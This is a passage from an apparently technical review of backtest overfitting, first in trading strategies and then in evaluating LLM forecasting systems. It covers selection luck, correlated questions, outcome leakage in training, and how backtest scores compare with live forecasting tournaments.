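where *λ* is negative if the winner did worse than the median strategy. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of divisions with a negative *λ*. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if this share is above 5%.

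If the strategies are worthless, the winner's rank in the other half should be random, so the share should be around 50%. The method gave 55% for the 8,800 trading rules on random prices. The researchers then added a real pattern to the prices, a slight rise in the first five days of each month, and the share fell to 13%. The method can evidently distinguish the two cases, although the real pattern would still have failed the 5% rule.

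In another test, they mixed one good strategy with 99 worthless ones over 1,000 days. The estimated probability of overfitting was 70% to 80% when the good strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1, and 10% to 20% when it had a ratio of 2. These simulations exaggerate the problem, because the researchers adjusted each worthless strategy to have a ratio of exactly zero over the whole record. A worthless strategy that did well in one half of the record therefore had to do badly in the other. This is why the method gave nearly 100%, not 50%, when all the strategies were worthless.

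Bailey and colleagues also describe how a researcher can misuse the method. The winner's rank is misleading if the researcher leaves failed attempts out of the comparison or adds hopeless strategies that make the winner look good. If someone keeps adjusting a strategy until its probability of overfitting is low, the result will be overfitted to the test itself. The probability can also be high even when the strategies are good. If they are all about equally good, the past winner has no lasting advantage over the others and will often fall below the median.

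### What happened after the backtests

Returns do fall after the period that researchers studied, though overfitting is not the only cause. For each of their 97 predictors, McLean and Pontiff measured the return from buying the fifth of shares it rated best and betting against the fifth it rated worst. The average return was 0.58% a month in the original samples. Compared with that, it was 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

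If all the predictors had been flukes, their returns should have vanished as soon as the original samples ended. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, because some investors probably learned of the findings before publication and traded on them. Such trading raises the prices of the recommended shares and reduces later returns. They treat the further drop of 32 percentage points as a lower limit on the effect of publication. These estimates are not very stable. In their 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, the two declines were about 10% and 35%.

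Bailey and López de Prado give more weight to false discoveries. In *Finance Is Not Excused*, they cite Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang, who retested 452 published predictors while reducing the influence of the smallest companies. Of those predictors, 65% missed the ordinary significance threshold, a *t*-statistic of 1.96, and 82% missed a stricter one of 2.78. These results conflict less with McLean and Pontiff's than they seem to. McLean and Pontiff mostly gave every company equal weight, so small companies counted for much more, and a predictor may work only among shares that are hard to trade in large amounts. A predictor can also have some value even if it misses a significance threshold.

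*Why and how systematic strategies decay* looks for features that predict how far a published strategy's Sharpe ratio will fall. The year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation, and the decline grows by five percentage points with each later year. This fits both explanations, because later researchers had more computing power to search for strategies and later investors had more money to exploit them. The number of operations needed to calculate a strategy's signal also matters, which points more clearly to overfitting, because a complicated formula offers more opportunities to fit past noise.

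Commercial products have done worse than academic predictors. According to Bailey and López de Prado, a 2015 study of US exchange-traded funds launched between 1993 and 2014 found that their strategies beat the market by about 5% a year before launch, mostly in backtests, and roughly matched it afterwards. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarises a study of 215 strategies promoted by investment banks, in which the median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading. Neither comparison isolates overfitting, because a company may launch a product just after that type of investment has done unusually well.

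Stronger evidence comes from a study that recorded how many backtests users had run on each strategy. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests of 888 trading algorithms, written by users of the online platform Quantopian, with at least six months of later data. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest. Overfitting predicts this pattern, and investors copying published ideas can't easily explain it, since most of the algorithms were private. The weak correlation is less conclusive, because luck alone gives an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over six months a standard deviation of about 1.4. Even an unbiased backtest would have predicted these results poorly.

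### Counting the tries

Nearly all the corrections require knowing what the researcher tried, which published backtests almost never report. Bailey and colleagues make this complaint themselves, and it applies less to their mathematics than to its use on other people's results. Researchers can solve the problem for their own work by keeping a complete record of what they try. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system that automatically logs every distinct strategy its search evaluates and calculates the deflated Sharpe ratio from that log. But a log cannot recover the tries behind an old paper or include those of other researchers who searched the same price history.

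It is also hard to decide which looks at the data count as tests, as *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) notes. A researcher who remembers the crash of 2008 and designs a rule that sells early in a crisis has used the data without running a backtest.

Counting every try can make the test too strict. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports a log of 545 tries, most of which measured something other than a Sharpe ratio. With only 139 days of test data, the strategies had to beat a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, and none came close. That hurdle is probably too high because it treats all 545 tries as independent. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) instead groups similar strategies and counts each group as one try, although the count then depends on how the researcher forms the groups.

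The hurdle rises slowly with the number of tries. Going from 100 independent tries to 1,000 raises the expected best result from 2.53 to 3.26 standard deviations. An investor who knows the number of tries only to within a factor of ten can calculate the hurdle for both ends of the range, and doesn't need the exact number if the strategy clears the higher hurdle.

A high standard of proof also leads funds to reject some strategies that work. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that it takes 43 years of data to distinguish a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from noise with 99.9% confidence. Few markets stay similar for that long, so a fund that insisted on such evidence would miss many modest but real opportunities. Some professionals instead cut every backtested Sharpe ratio in half. Bailey and López de Prado object that this has no scientific basis, and the formula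 for the expected best supports them. Half of a ratio produced by luck is still too high, and a strategy that was the only one tried may not need to have its ratio halved.

These corrections for repeated tries do not detect bad data. A strategy that uses figures investors did not yet have may do well in every block of the record, and its probability of backtest overfitting will then be close to zero. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* adds that the same strategy can produce materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, even if it passes every test for overfitting.

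## Picking the best forecaster after many tries

Developers can reword a forecasting system's prompt, switch to another language model, let the system read ten articles instead of five, or average several forecasts instead of using one. They usually test all the versions on the same resolved questions, keep the best one, and report its score. That score reflects luck on those questions as well as skill, and the luck won't carry over to new ones. Choosing a version by its test results can therefore cause overfitting even if the model's weights never change.

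When a developer tests many versions of a forecaster and picks the one with the highest score, luck inflates that score, even if the questions have no leaks. Testing on more questions reduces this overfitting but doesn't fix leakage, which raises the score of any system that can use the leaked information, even if the developer tests only one.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes two choices that the company Mantic made using scores. Mantic searched for the best way to divide five forecasts among several language models, using questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The best mixture took two forecasts from Mantic's own trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. With ten candidate models, there would be 2,002 possible mixtures. Many are nearly identical, so luck has far less effect than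 it would in 2,002 independent tries, but it still accounts for some of the winner's lead over any single model. Mantic also chose this tournament over a more recent one because scores in the newer tournament separated strong forecasters from weak ones less clearly.

### How large the lucky gain is

Suppose a developer tests 100 variants of a system on 300 independent questions, and all 100 are equally good. On any one question, a variant's Brier score differs from the average of all the variants by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.20. If these differences are independent, a variant's average over 300 questions has a standard deviation of 0.20/√300, or about 0.0115. By the formula that finance uses for worthless trading strategies, the best of 100 should come out 2.53 standard deviations ahead:

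$$2.53 \times \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 0.029$$

If every variant's true score is 0.200, the developer will typically report about 0.171. This apparent gain of about 0.029 is more than three times the 0.008 gap between the two best models on FABench, which has about the same number of questions.

Trying fewer variants only partly helps, since the best of ten still gains about 0.018 from luck. Adding questions reduces this gain slowly, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The developer would need about 2,560 independent questions to reduce the gain for 100 variants to 0.01.

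Real questions are seldom independent. A test may ask six questions about one election or one war, and a variant that misjudges the event will probably do badly on all six. If *n* questions fall into equal groups of *m*, and the score differences of two questions in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of questions is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Every question counts in full when *ρ* = 0, and each group counts as one question when *ρ* = 1. If the 300 questions form 50 groups of six with a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of questions is 300/(1 + 5 × 0.8) = 60. The lucky gain is then 2.53 × 0.20/√60, about 0.065, which is more than twice the earlier figure.

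Correlation between questions can make the margin of error much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of whether language models can recommend repairs for industrial machines, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so its roughly 5,200 questions carry as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this raises the margin of error on a model's accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the paper concludes that the test can't separate three leading models. That may be too pessimistic, because the models answered the same questions, and comparing them question by question would remove some of the variation caused by question difficulty.

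Forecast-Dojo has a milder version of the problem. Ye and colleagues ask about each event on several dates, so the 797 forecasts in their test cover only 230 events. If forecasts about the same event had a correlation of 0.8, the 797 forecasts would carry about as much information as 268 independent ones.

### Variants that resemble each other

The example also overstates the gain from luck because it assumes that the variants' errors are unrelated. Two prompts for the same model will usually produce similar forecasts, and a surprise that hurts every variant equally can't put one of them ahead. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of *r*, the gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − *r*).

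Even models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters had found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. A correlation of 0.77 would roughly halve the lucky gain, from 0.029 to 0.014 with independent questions and from 0.065 to 0.031 with grouped ones. This estimate is rough because Spiro measured the correlation of the errors *p* − *y*, not of Brier scores.

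A published comparison of two models gives a similar figure. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a small model that beat OpenAI's o1 by 0.011 on 1,265 questions. The result was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%, which implies that the difference between the two models' scores on a single question had a standard deviation of about 0.15 to 0.21. This is √2 times the standard deviation of one model's difference from the average, which is therefore about 0.10 to 0.15. Using that range in place of 0.20 gives a lucky gain of 0.015 to 0.022 with 100 variants and 300 independent questions.

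Some reported wins are small enough that they may be luck. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) report that their trained model beat every leading model they tested. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was only 0.002, with Brier scores of 0.254 and 0.256 on 265 questions. If the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.20 per question, the standard error of this comparison is 0.012, six times the lead. Both models also did slightly worse than always answering 0.5. The trained model's leads over the other three models, 0.019 to 0.032, are harder to attribute to luck.

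### Gambling on shared causes

When many answers share a cause, a test also rewards forecasters for gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with an as-of date in September 2024 and questions about US politics and the economy in 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both possible winners and averages them. A forecaster that assumes one winner will do better than the honest one on most of the test if the guess is right, and worse if it is wrong.

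Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a coin game. If a single hidden fair coin lands heads, each of *N* visible coins has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if it lands tails, each has a 1/3 chance. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 2/3, another always gives it 1/3, and a calibrated forecaster, who doesn't know how the hidden coin landed, gives it 1/2. Each forecaster's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, and scores closer to zero are better. The table shows the expected score per toss.

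| Forecast for heads | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (calibrated) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The calibrated forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins when there are many tosses, because one of the two gamblers has always guessed the hidden coin correctly. The Brier score has the same weakness. A gambler's expected score is 0.222 after a right guess and 0.333 after a wrong one, while the calibrated forecaster's is 0.25. A tester who keeps the winner will therefore choose a gambler and report a score of about 0.222. In the next game, with a new hidden coin, that gambler's expected score is 0.278, which is worse than the calibrated forecaster's 0.25.

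Adding more tosses doesn't solve the problem. Any two visible coins have a correlation of 1/9, so the effective number of tosses can never exceed nine. A test with 1,000 questions that all depend on one election in this way would provide about as much information as nine independent questions.

People gamble deliberately when only the winner gets a prize. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize his chance of finishing first rather than his chance of getting each one right. He also preferred answers that few competitors had chosen, since a correct but popular answer would not have put him ahead. Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen showed in 2021 that the incentive to gamble exists even when the outcomes are unrelated.

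Paleka and colleagues have no evidence that language models gamble in this way, and they doubt it because the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But even without deliberate gambling, if some variants happen to lean towards one party and some towards the other, the test will favour those that leaned towards the winner.

### Training on past questions

Developers increasingly train the model itself on resolved questions, usually by reinforcement learning. The model makes several forecasts for each question, a program scores them against the outcome, and training makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely. The outcome of one training question can then reveal the answer to another, a form of leakage that doesn't occur when developers only choose among prompts.

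Suppose a model trains on a question about who will win a presidential election, then on one about who will win the party primaries earlier that year. Once it has learned who became president, it can work out who won the primary in the president's party. Training then rewards it for remembering the election result rather than for forecasting the primary.

Sorting the questions by date prevents this example but only partly solves the problem. By the time the model reaches a question, it has been trained on the outcomes of all the earlier ones, so it is trained to forecast from the latest of those outcomes instead of from its original training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that this teaches only short-range forecasting. A question with a long horizon can still leak, because a model that reaches a question with an as-of date in January and a resolution date in December will have been trained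 on outcomes from June.

Turtel and colleagues trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions in date order, using each question only once. They report that repeated passes led to severe overfitting because the model had already learned the outcomes. By contrast, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* found no notable difference between sorted and shuffled questions. That finding is reassuring but not conclusive, because it relies on a validation set (used to compare designs) of only 207 questions, too few to reveal a small effect.

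In the same paper, training a model on 30,000 questions without removing answers leaked in their text made its forecasts worse, possibly because it learned to look for the answer instead of reasoning. Training on a third as many questions, all fully filtered, improved its forecasts.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on the few months after its cutoff will pick up biases specific to those months, even if the data is free of leakage. Zhang and Stadie's informed twin picked up a similar bias, towards answering no.

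### Separating training from testing

Leakage from training questions into the test inflates a model's score, whereas leakage between training questions mainly spoils what the model learns. To prevent leakage into the test, the as-of date of every test question must come after the last outcome in the training set. This is the same idea as purging in finance. Turtel and colleagues (2025) followed it, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did too in *AlphaBet*, where they trained and tested a model on Forecast-Dojo. Its training events all closed before March 2026, its test events all opened from March onward, and it leaves out any event that crosses the boundary.

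Splitting training and test questions by forecast date can still let a model train on outcomes from the test period. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on forecasts dated up to 30 January 2025 and tested it on forecasts dated from 1 February. Some training questions resolved several weeks after their forecast dates, so the model could have learned outcomes from February before making forecasts as of 1 February.

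For example, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) includes a question on whether the Trump administration would announce the suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March. The question has an as-of date of 15 January 2026. A model trained on it and tested on forecasts dated from 16 January could use the outcome to forecast India's exports.

Afifi and colleagues instead split their questions by resolution date, so that every test question resolved after the training questions. But each test question had an as-of date 7 to 90 days before it resolved. Training could therefore have taught the model outcomes from up to three months after that date.

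The table compares the rules. The last column gives the maximum time between a test question's as-of date and the latest outcome the model may have learned in this training.

| Work | How it separates test from training | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Test forecasts come after the last training outcome | None |
| Ye and colleagues, *AlphaBet* | Test events open after all training events close | None |
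| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | Test events come after the last training event | About a month |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Test forecasts come after the last training forecast | Several weeks |
| Afifi and colleagues | Test questions resolve after all training questions | Up to 90 days |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | Test questions are not in the training set | Up to nine months |

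Mantic's overlap is the most serious. Its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and its test questions came from April to June 2025. Training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. That put the model marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading models. Those models all had cutoffs before the tournament began, so only Mantic's model had trained on outcomes from later in 2025. The overlap could easily account for a lead this small.

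The overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, training on the outcomes improved the score by only 3 points instead of 7. If the gain came mainly from remembered outcomes, it should have been large in both cases. But this comparison isn't conclusive, because the summaries for the later training questions also contained news from after the test period.

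Turtel and colleagues' 2026 result is more robust. On 293 Metaculus questions, training improved their model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179, a much larger gain than the lucky one in the worked example. Part of the improvement came from better calibration, since the average gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from 0.22 to 0.10. A model can learn to be less overconfident without remembering any outcomes.

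Some developers avoid the problem by training on questions nobody can answer yet. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, rewarded a model for matching the current Polymarket price of 512 open questions. No outcomes can leak this way, but the model learns to imitate the crowd. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, another language model grades the forecaster's searches and reasoning without access to the outcome, so training depends on how accurately the grader scores reasoning. *FutureWorld* (2026) keeps outcomes as the reward but uses a rolling stream of live questions, so training has to wait for them to resolve.

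### Limiting the effect of luck

The most direct remedy is a hold-out set that the developer uses only once. With 300 independent questions, a developer could pick the winner on 150 and test it on the other 150. The selection doesn't bias the second score, but halving the number of questions raises its standard error from 0.012 to 0.016.

When questions share causes, splitting them at random doesn't make the test set independent of the set used to pick a variant. If half of the questions about an election go into each set, a variant that bet on the eventual winner will do well in both. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* has a mild version of this problem. The researchers left the test set alone until the end, but they chose their design on questions from July 2025, which falls within the test period of May to August. The two sets use different newspapers, but those newspapers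 may have reported the same events. *AlphaBet* separates the two sets in time by choosing among versions of the model on events that closed in January and February 2026 and testing on events from March to May.

In 2026, Turtel and colleagues fixed their training procedure in advance and had no validation set, so they didn't use any questions to choose between versions. The drawback of this approach is that a developer misses improvements they could find by comparing designs.

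Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods, each with its own as-of date. If only the resolution dates differed, the same election would be undecided in every test, and a single lucky bet on it could win them all. If each of four periods instead depends on a different 50/50 event, a forecaster that guesses at random has a 1 in 16 chance of being right every time. A developer who tries 100 such forecasters would still expect about six to succeed. New models also have too short a window of clean events for several periods, so this remedy is easier to use with older models.

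Testers should also group related forecasts when they calculate margins of error. *AlphaBet* repeatedly draws events at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and includes all the forecasts for each event drawn. The spread of the resulting scores gives the margin of error. This accounts for links between forecasts about the same event, but not for links between different events affected by the same war or recession.

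Grouping also works poorly when there are few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual calculations then underestimate the error, and that the standard corrections only partly help. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating margins of error for grouped questions, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly gave reliable margins at every sample size. If nearly all the questions depend on one election, there is effectively one group, and the test can't show how the forecaster would have done had the other candidate won.

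Finally, developers can publish how many variants they tried. Turtel and colleagues describe at least six trained versions, which makes a rough correction possible for their 2025 result. If a reader divides the usual 5% threshold by six to allow for six comparisons, the best version's lead over o1 is no longer significant, but its lead of 0.025 over the untrained model still is. This correction is somewhat too strict because the six versions resemble each other. If developers published every variant's forecast on every question, readers could use White's Reality Check, which accounts for the resemblance.

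The count of attempts should include repeated runs of the same design. Levy trained a small model on school maths problems, treating each answer as a probability, so that an answer of 60 became 100 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. He did this twice with different random draws. One run performed more like a model trained on the true answers, and the other more like a model rewarded only for the format of its replies. A developer who repeated the training with the same settings and reported the best run would be selecting for luck.

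## Whether retrospective scores match live results

Live tests are the best outside check on a backtest, because nobody knows the outcomes when the systems answer. If a backtest has controlled for leakage, biased questions and overfitting, its scores should resemble those the same systems earn live. The two tests can agree on the order of the systems or on their approximate scores. A backtest that overstates every system's accuracy equally still ranks them correctly, which is enough for choosing between two prompts but not for deciding whether a system forecasts better than people.

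### How the live tests work

ForecastBench participants see the market price for each question taken from a prediction platform, as it stood ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the benchmark's public code and data to explain the scoring. For each platform question, the leaderboard takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts that of the market price on the due date. It averages the differences and converts them to an index:

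$$\text{index} = 100\,\big(1 - \sqrt{\text{average difference} + C}\big)$$

*C* is the market's own average Brier score. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always answers 50% gets about 50.

FutureX takes new questions every week from 195 websites and sorts them into four difficulty levels, from questions with a few options to open-ended questions and exact numbers. The hardest level counts for 40% of the score and the easiest for 10%. Systems give answers without probabilities, so FutureX can't be used to measure whether they are overconfident. Prophet Arena, another live test, scores probabilities, but Wang and colleagues rate it as only partly open to systems that do their own research.

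The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots compete for prizes. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions and the professionals answered 99 of them, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

### The superhuman claim of 2024

In 2024, Long Phan and three colleagues at the Center for AI Safety published *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Their evidence was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, gives the model's Brier score as 0.0934 and the human crowd's as 0.0952.

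The lead depended on Platt scaling, a correction that uses a fitted curve to make forecasts more or less extreme. Without it, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's uncorrected forecasts. The lead was also small. Even if the difference between the two squared errors had a standard deviation of only 0.10 across questions, the standard error would be 0.0075, four times the lead.

Danny Halawi, whose own 2024 system had nearly matched the crowd in a backtest, tested Phan and colleagues' system on different questions and could not reproduce the result. He also questioned GPT-4o's training cutoff. If the model was trained on information from after its stated cutoff, its training data may have included the answers to some of the 177 questions. Nikos Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch criticised the paper at length in *Contra Papers Claiming Superhuman AI Forecasting*. Google's date filter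 could also have let later information through. Phan and colleagues had added a filter for articles that obviously contained such information, but Paleka and colleagues point out that such filters miss some leaks.

Halawi's retest was informal, and failure on new questions can't show which flaw was responsible. But live results from the same period also made the claim implausible. In the first ForecastBench results, published in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were roughly level with the median forecast from members of the public. In Metaculus's tournament for the third quarter of 2024, professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the best bots. These tests covered other systems, so they don't directly refute the paper, but a superhuman forecaster would have been far ahead of every forecaster in them.

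*AI forecasting in 2026* lists a system that scored 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. The rounds were originally a live test, but they had already resolved when the system was evaluated, so its result is a backtest. The review treats such results as inconclusive and recommends live tournaments.

### Standings in late 2026

The best systems have since caught up, or nearly caught up, with expert forecasters. The most recent evidence comes from Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the top ten bots with professional forecasters. A score of zero means the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

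| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far from significant (*p* = 0.935). That *p*-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is also consistent with a true gap of six points in either direction. The bots have improved by much more than that since 2025. The best individual professionals still did better than any bot, taking the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten.

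Superforecasters still led ForecastBench in October 2025, but in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a *p*-value of 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had *p*-values of 0.14 to 0.16. A modest human lead could also produce these values, so they don't establish equality. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on platform questions.

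Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The objection is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute has planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results are more persuasive here because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. The Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete, also shows signs of parity. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted five AI systems in its top ten in August. He works with an AI forecasting company and had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best people.

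Market prices are harder to match. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* tested AI systems on 126 Polymarket questions that resolved around the start of September 2026. The market had a Brier score of 0.134. The best system, a small model trained for forecasting, scored 0.147, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.205. If the difference in squared error between a system and the market has a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.018. Chance could then explain the gap between the best system and the market, but it is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's larger gap.

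### Comparing backtests with later results

Chai and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a backtest and a live test. They plotted scores from Agentic Time Machine, their backtest with filtered web search, against live FutureX scores from one week in May 2026. The correlation was 0.92, and they concluded that the backtest closely reflects real forecasting ability.

The plot's 11 points come from only five systems. Three of the systems contribute three backtest runs each, and each system's runs are paired with a single live score. Four of the five systems also use the same model, GPT-5.4. If the correlation came from five independent systems, its 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.99. One week of live results is also a noisy standard, since Chai and colleagues' own system placed fourth, second, first and sixth in four consecutive weeks.

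The correlation also doesn't show whether backtest scores are too high or too low overall. If leaks added ten points to every backtest score, the correlation would still be 0.92. The result is encouraging for developers comparing designs built on one model, but it can't support a claim that a system has matched human forecasters.

How well scores match in ranking can differ widely from how well they match in level, as happened when Li and colleagues tested FinCAD, their method for subtracting a model's memory of share prices from its trading decisions. The table shows the rank correlations for their 11 models alongside average Sharpe ratios, calculated from their figures for each model.

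| Test | Average Sharpe ratio | Rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020, no correction | 0.34 | 0.779 |
| 2010–2020, names masked | 0.30 | 0.547 |
| 2010–2020, told to ignore the future | 0.38 | 0.482 |
| 2010–2020, FinCAD | 0.18 | 0.846 |
| 2025, no correction | 0.50 | – |

FinCAD brought the ranking closer to that of 2025 but moved the average further away. The instruction brought the average closer, but at the same time made the ranking less similar. The averages can't be expected to match, because trading results depend on how the market moved as well as on the model's judgement. Market movements also affect the simple test of whether profits shrink after the training cutoff. In this case profits grew after the cutoff, even though the models could have remembered prices only from before it.

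The improvement in ranking also depends on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. It had the second-best Sharpe ratio in 2010–2020 but only the seventh-best in 2025, and FinCAD lowered its 2010–2020 rank to fifth. When Li and colleagues left this model out, FinCAD no longer improved the correlation.

Forecasting scores can also improve after a cutoff for reasons unrelated to the model. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without search. Four Claude models improved from scores of 0.196 to 0.220 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 to scores of 0.183 to 0.192 on those resolved from mid-2025 on. Two Qwen models with cutoffs in October 2023, before either period, improved by about as much, so the later questions were probably easier. The comparison is imperfect because three of the Claude models had cutoffs after the later period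 began.

Backtests and live tests can also give different results on whether AI has caught up with the market. In FABench, Wang and colleagues' backtest, six of eight models scored within 3 index points of the market on 54 questions, some of them above it. In the live Polymarket test, every system trailed the market. Leakage may explain the difference, but FABench also used newer models and included questions with deadlines months away, while the live questions were a day from resolution, when the price already reflects nearly all the news. Only one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was included in both tests, and it came last in each.

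### What live tests get wrong

Live tests favour questions that resolve quickly. FutureX has a forecast horizon of one week, and Metaculus's tournaments have horizons of a few months. ForecastBench includes questions with longer horizons, but they can't be scored until they resolve. Its superforecasters answered 90 platform questions in July 2024, and only 57 had resolved by August 2026. If some of those 57 had later deadlines and resolved early because the event happened, the live test has the same selection problem as a backtest.

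Small samples make the human baseline uncertain too. On those 57 questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was better than the market's by 0.017, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035.

Forecasters who submit later can also use newer information. Dominus found that the market prices shown to participants had a Brier score of 0.0843, while prices on the due date ten days later scored 0.0767. This improvement of 0.0076 is larger than the 0.0047 by which Cassi's system led the superforecasters on platform questions, so a system that looked up current prices before submitting could gain a decisive advantage.

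Even live scores are hard to compare across dates. The superforecasters' index on platform questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed and their average difference from the market had stayed the same. The index fell because the market's average error *C* had risen by 37% as new questions resolved.

### Systems that copy the crowd

A system can score well on platform questions by repeating the market price. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its questions. But half of the questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would be close to the market, so this doesn't prove copying.

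The effect of showing the price is clearer. ForecastBench runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without it. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, little better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models typically did worse than the price they were shown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* also reports a benefit from crowd forecasts for Cassi. A version of its system that adjusts forecasts towards the crowd's beat the unadjusted version by nearly 0.01.

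Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. The figure of 442 is too high because the test compared entries with the price on the due date, which was more accurate than the one displayed. Copying the displayed price would also have scored worse than the due-date price. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 did no better than they would have by copying the displayed price.

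Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the due-date price in tests without that correction (*p* = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were always the human baseline. But Cassi's system had attracted attention because it was leading on mostly the same questions, so its result still includes some of the luck that helped put it in the lead.

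### Scoring the edge over the crowd

Paleka and colleagues propose that benchmarks measure how much a system improves on the crowd, and that testers then let it see the crowd's forecast. A copier would score zero. Write *c* for the market price, *y* for the outcome and *d* for the amount by which the system departs from the price. Its gain over the crowd is

$$(c-y)^2 - (c+d-y)^2 = 2d\,(y-c) - d^2$$

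The first term is positive when the system's forecast moves from the price towards the outcome. The second is a penalty for any move away from the price, so a system gains on average only if its moves are in the right direction often enough to outweigh the penalty for their size.

Testers have good reasons to show systems the market price. They can't reliably hide it, since it may appear in training text or search results, and some systems will find more of this information than others. Human forecasters see the price too, and in practice anyone using an AI forecast can look it up. In a backtest, the tester would need the stored price from the as-of date and should score against that same price. ForecastBench leaves a ten-day gap between the two prices, which penalises systems for news that came out after the price they saw.

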